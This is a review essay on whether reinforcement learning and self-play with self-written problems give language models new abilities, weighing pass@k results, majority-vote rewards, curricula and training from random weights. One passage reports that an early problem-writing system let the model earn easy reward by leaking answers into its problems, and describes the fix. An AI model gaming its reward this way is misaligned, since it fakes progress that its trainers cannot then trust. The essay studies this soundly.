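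A more practical version of the argument takes all solutions whose probability is below a small threshold and limits how much their total probability can grow in one step. But at a factor of 1.1 per step, a probability could still grow nearly 200-million-fold in 200 steps.

The formula also treats each problem separately, whereas real training changes weights that all problems share. A solver with a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a solution will in practice never sample one, so it can learn to solve that problem only by training on others. Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned to search large graphs this way, by training on smaller ones. A curriculum is supposed to work mainly through this kind of transfer, which the proof leaves out.

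Systems without an outside verifier should be more limited. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that depend only on the model's own output, such as R-Zero's majority vote. In their analysis, each completed update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant factor. If 40% of rollouts give that answer and the factor is 2.7, the share rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three updates, whether or not the answer is right.

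He and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. The model's preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only 3 of them. On the other 22, training increased its confidence in the answer it already preferred.

Another of their results doesn't fit this account as well. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, using majority votes as labels. Before training, the majority answer from 1,024 attempts was right on 50.8% of the problems. After training, single attempts were right 68.1% of the time. Making each majority answer more common would only have pushed accuracy towards 50.8%, so training probably did something else as well, such as changing some wrong majority answers to right ones.

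Practice on one problem presumably affected the others. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained the small model on problems it kept getting wrong, and it began to solve two problems it hadn't practised on. They take the AIME result as evidence that the trained model can solve more problems than the base model. But they compared the trained model with the base model's majority vote, not with its pass@1024, so the base model may already have produced the right answers in a minority of its attempts.

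The researchers expect outside checks to overcome the limits of rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. Their first test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 3, 4 and 5 can make 17 as 3 × 4 + 5. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and small models that marked their own solutions improved more than models rewarded for confidence. But the experiment measured ordinary accuracy on puzzles from an existing collection, so it shows that self-checking is a better reward, not that it produces new abilities.

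### New versions of hard problems

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, report large gains at pass@32 from problems that the solver writes itself. Their system starts with human-written problems that have known answers. When the solver gets one right only occasionally, it reads one of its own correct solutions and writes a new problem that should have the same answer. In an invented example, the original problem asks for the longer side of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 24. The solver might then write, "Two numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 24. What is the larger one?" The answer is still 6, so nobody has to label the new problem.

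The model could earn an easy reward by giving the answer away in the problem, and early versions of the system allowed this. Liang and colleagues therefore reward a new problem only if the solver's success rate on it is moderate. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 problems and compared the method with several alternatives. The scores are averages over six sets of competition problems:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
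|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 22.5 | 44.6 |
| Ordinary RLVR for longer | 24.6 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary RLVR with more rollouts on hard problems | 21.7 | 50.9 |
| New versions of easier problems | 22.8 | 42.8 |
| New versions of hard problems | 27.9 | 53.1 |

The full method beat ordinary RLVR by 8.5 points at pass@32, but extra rollouts on the old hard problems alone gave 6.3 of those points. The new problems made more difference at pass@1, where the extra rollouts didn't help. So the result is good evidence for doing more rollouts on hard problems, but weaker evidence that writing new problems expands what a model can solve.

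Liang and colleagues also raised k to 1,024. On AIME, both ordinary RLVR and their method stayed ahead of the starting model throughout. On MATH-500, the starting model eventually overtook ordinary RLVR but not their method. The new-ability hypothesis predicts this pattern, but AIME's whole-number answers make it vulnerable to lucky guesses at such a large k, and each year's AIME has only 30 problems. They also used AIME scores to choose which saved models to compare in the table, and two of the table's six tests are AIME.

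The gains weren't uniform. On the hardest of the six sets, pass@32 was 16.7, compared with 18.3 for ordinary RLVR. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.6%, compared with 87.0% for ordinary RLVR, probably because every answer in the training set was a whole number. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answers raised accuracy to 88.6%.

### Building new skills from old ones

A more direct test is to train a model on separate skills and see whether it can solve problems that need both. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on single skills above 69%, but models usually failed on problems that combined them. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

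*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if the model has first seen worked examples of combining them. The problems were chains of small calculations, each using the result of the last. A model that had seen two-step examples improved substantially when trained on chains of three to five steps. The same training had no effect if the model had never seen a chain, even though it could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that an earlier study got models to combine skills without such examples, so the examples may not always be necessary.

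Among the experiments with language models, Sun and colleagues' sorting puzzles are the best counterexample to the view that training only reinforces existing abilities. Their model failed all 128 attempts at every puzzle in one family, then mastered nearly all of those puzzles after practising on an easier family. Bad luck can't explain a change that large. However, people designed both families, and practising on other easy puzzles didn't help, so a model writing its own problems would have to find the useful easier puzzles itself.

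### Starting from random weights

A model that has read much of the internet might already have almost any ability in some weak form, so it is hard to tell whether self-written problems add an ability or reinforce one. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed this doubt in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by starting with random weights, which leave no existing abilities to reinforce.

Two small models, a generator and a learner, were trained together. The generator writes programs in a tiny programming language with instructions for changing memory cells, repeating steps and printing values. A computer runs each program, and the learner practises predicting the output one byte at a time. The language can express any computation, so in principle the generator could produce any pattern that a computer can.

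Rewarding difficulty would fail here, because a program that prints random bytes is as hard to predict as possible and teaches nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y),\; P \odot (\theta_{\text{half}} - \theta_{\text{now}})\right\rangle\right|$$

where $\nabla L(y)$ describes how the learner's weights would have to change to predict the output $y$ better, $\theta_{\text{now}}$ and $\theta_{\text{half}}$ are its weights now and halfway through the training so far, and $P$ rescales each weight. The reward is high when a new output would move the learner strongly along the line it has been moving on. If the learner can already predict an output, there is little left to change, and random output pushes the weights in unrelated directions. *CompassPlay* compares gradients in a similar way, but uses real problems as the reference.

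By round 512, the generator had written programs that print the Fibonacci numbers and other familiar sequences. In a sample of 164 million random programs, some printed simple arithmetic sequences, but none printed any of the others.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA without training it on any of them. Its predictions improved steadily with more self-play computing. It also learned simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input, and its accuracy was nearly perfect once it had seen enough examples. A learner that practised on random programs improved much more slowly, so the generator's choices mattered. Training on patterns from a hand-designed grammar worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

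The generator's output also became better training material over time. New learners trained on programs from longer runs picked up more structure and predicted natural data better. In Liu and colleagues' self-play experiment, by contrast, learnable information rose and fell without a trend.

This is the strongest evidence that a proposer, a solver and a computer can produce abilities that weren't there before. We can infer much less from it about the systems people use to train large models, because the largest learner had fewer than 25 million parameters and learned by predicting bytes, not by RLVR. The researchers also chose some training settings by checking predictions on real text and DNA, so a little outside information got in. The learner could pick up general patterns but no facts about the world, as one would expect from the information argument.

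### Other explanations for a gain

Pass@k can rise for reasons other than a model teaching itself. The most important is a stronger teacher, which can add abilities, as Yue and colleagues' comparison showed. MagicBeanStalk's results therefore can't show that a model goes beyond its limits on its own.

Benchmark problems may also have leaked into a model's original training text. The base model may then have memorized answers that it rarely gives, and reinforcement learning can make it give them more often, which looks like better reasoning at pass@1. Partly because of this concern, He and colleagues compared Qwen with Llama models. Half of the problems in Yang's first comparison came from DeepScaleR's own training collection, but the set of 1,060 problems excludes such overlap.

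A weak baseline has a similar effect, because a base model that answers in the wrong format or runs out of tokens will seem to gain an ability when training fixes either problem. Reported GSM8K scores for untrained Qwen3-4B differ by 15 points, which is more than most of the gains from self-play. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples in the prompt, which probably lowered the models' scores on single attempts. The base models still overtook the trained ones at large k despite this handicap, which makes the paper's conclusion more convincing.

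Training also uses computing that could have gone to more attempts by the base model. If it uses as much as 1,000 attempts per problem, the natural comparison for someone who wants those problems solved is the trained model's pass@1 against the base model's pass@1,000. Few studies make this comparison. AlphaProof's extra solutions don't settle the question either, because its practice on variants used far more computing than its searches.

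Short runs can mislead in both directions. Sun and colleagues' partial-credit run would have looked like a failure if stopped at step 400, just before its sudden rise, while R-Zero looks good after three rounds but poor after five. Long training doesn't guarantee new abilities. The model ProRL was trained for unusually long, and its developers reported that it could solve more problems than its base model, but it is one of the two small models that Yang found falling behind at large k.

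### Which evidence bears on which hypothesis

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Higher pass@1 | Nothing either way, since both hypotheses predict it |
| Base model ahead at large k | Training lost some problems, though it may have gained others |
| Trained model ahead at every k, with equal limits and no teacher | New ability, within that number of attempts |
| Problems that fail very many attempts and later succeed reliably | New ability, most directly |
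| Proofs about closed loops | Limits on systems that meet the proof's assumptions |
| Training from random weights | New ability is possible, but not how common it is |

The pass@k results for Absolute Zero's models are too uncertain to show a loss or a gain. Most of the stronger evidence that training reinforces old abilities comes from models trained on human-written problems. That evidence applies to self-written problems only if the proposer doesn't change how the solver learns, but a proposer might do so by supplying useful intermediate problems.

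The closest thing to direct evidence of new ability comes from theorem proving, where Bailey and colleagues' Self-Guided Self-Play proved about 130 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had missed in an average of roughly 1,200 attempts at each. Lean checks the proofs, which rules out lucky guesses. But these gains may not reflect new ability, because a theorem with a 0.1% solve rate would still go unproved in 1,200 attempts about 30% of the time, and the self-play run made twice as many attempts. SOAR's gains are even harder to classify, because its solver had failed each hard problem only 128 times.
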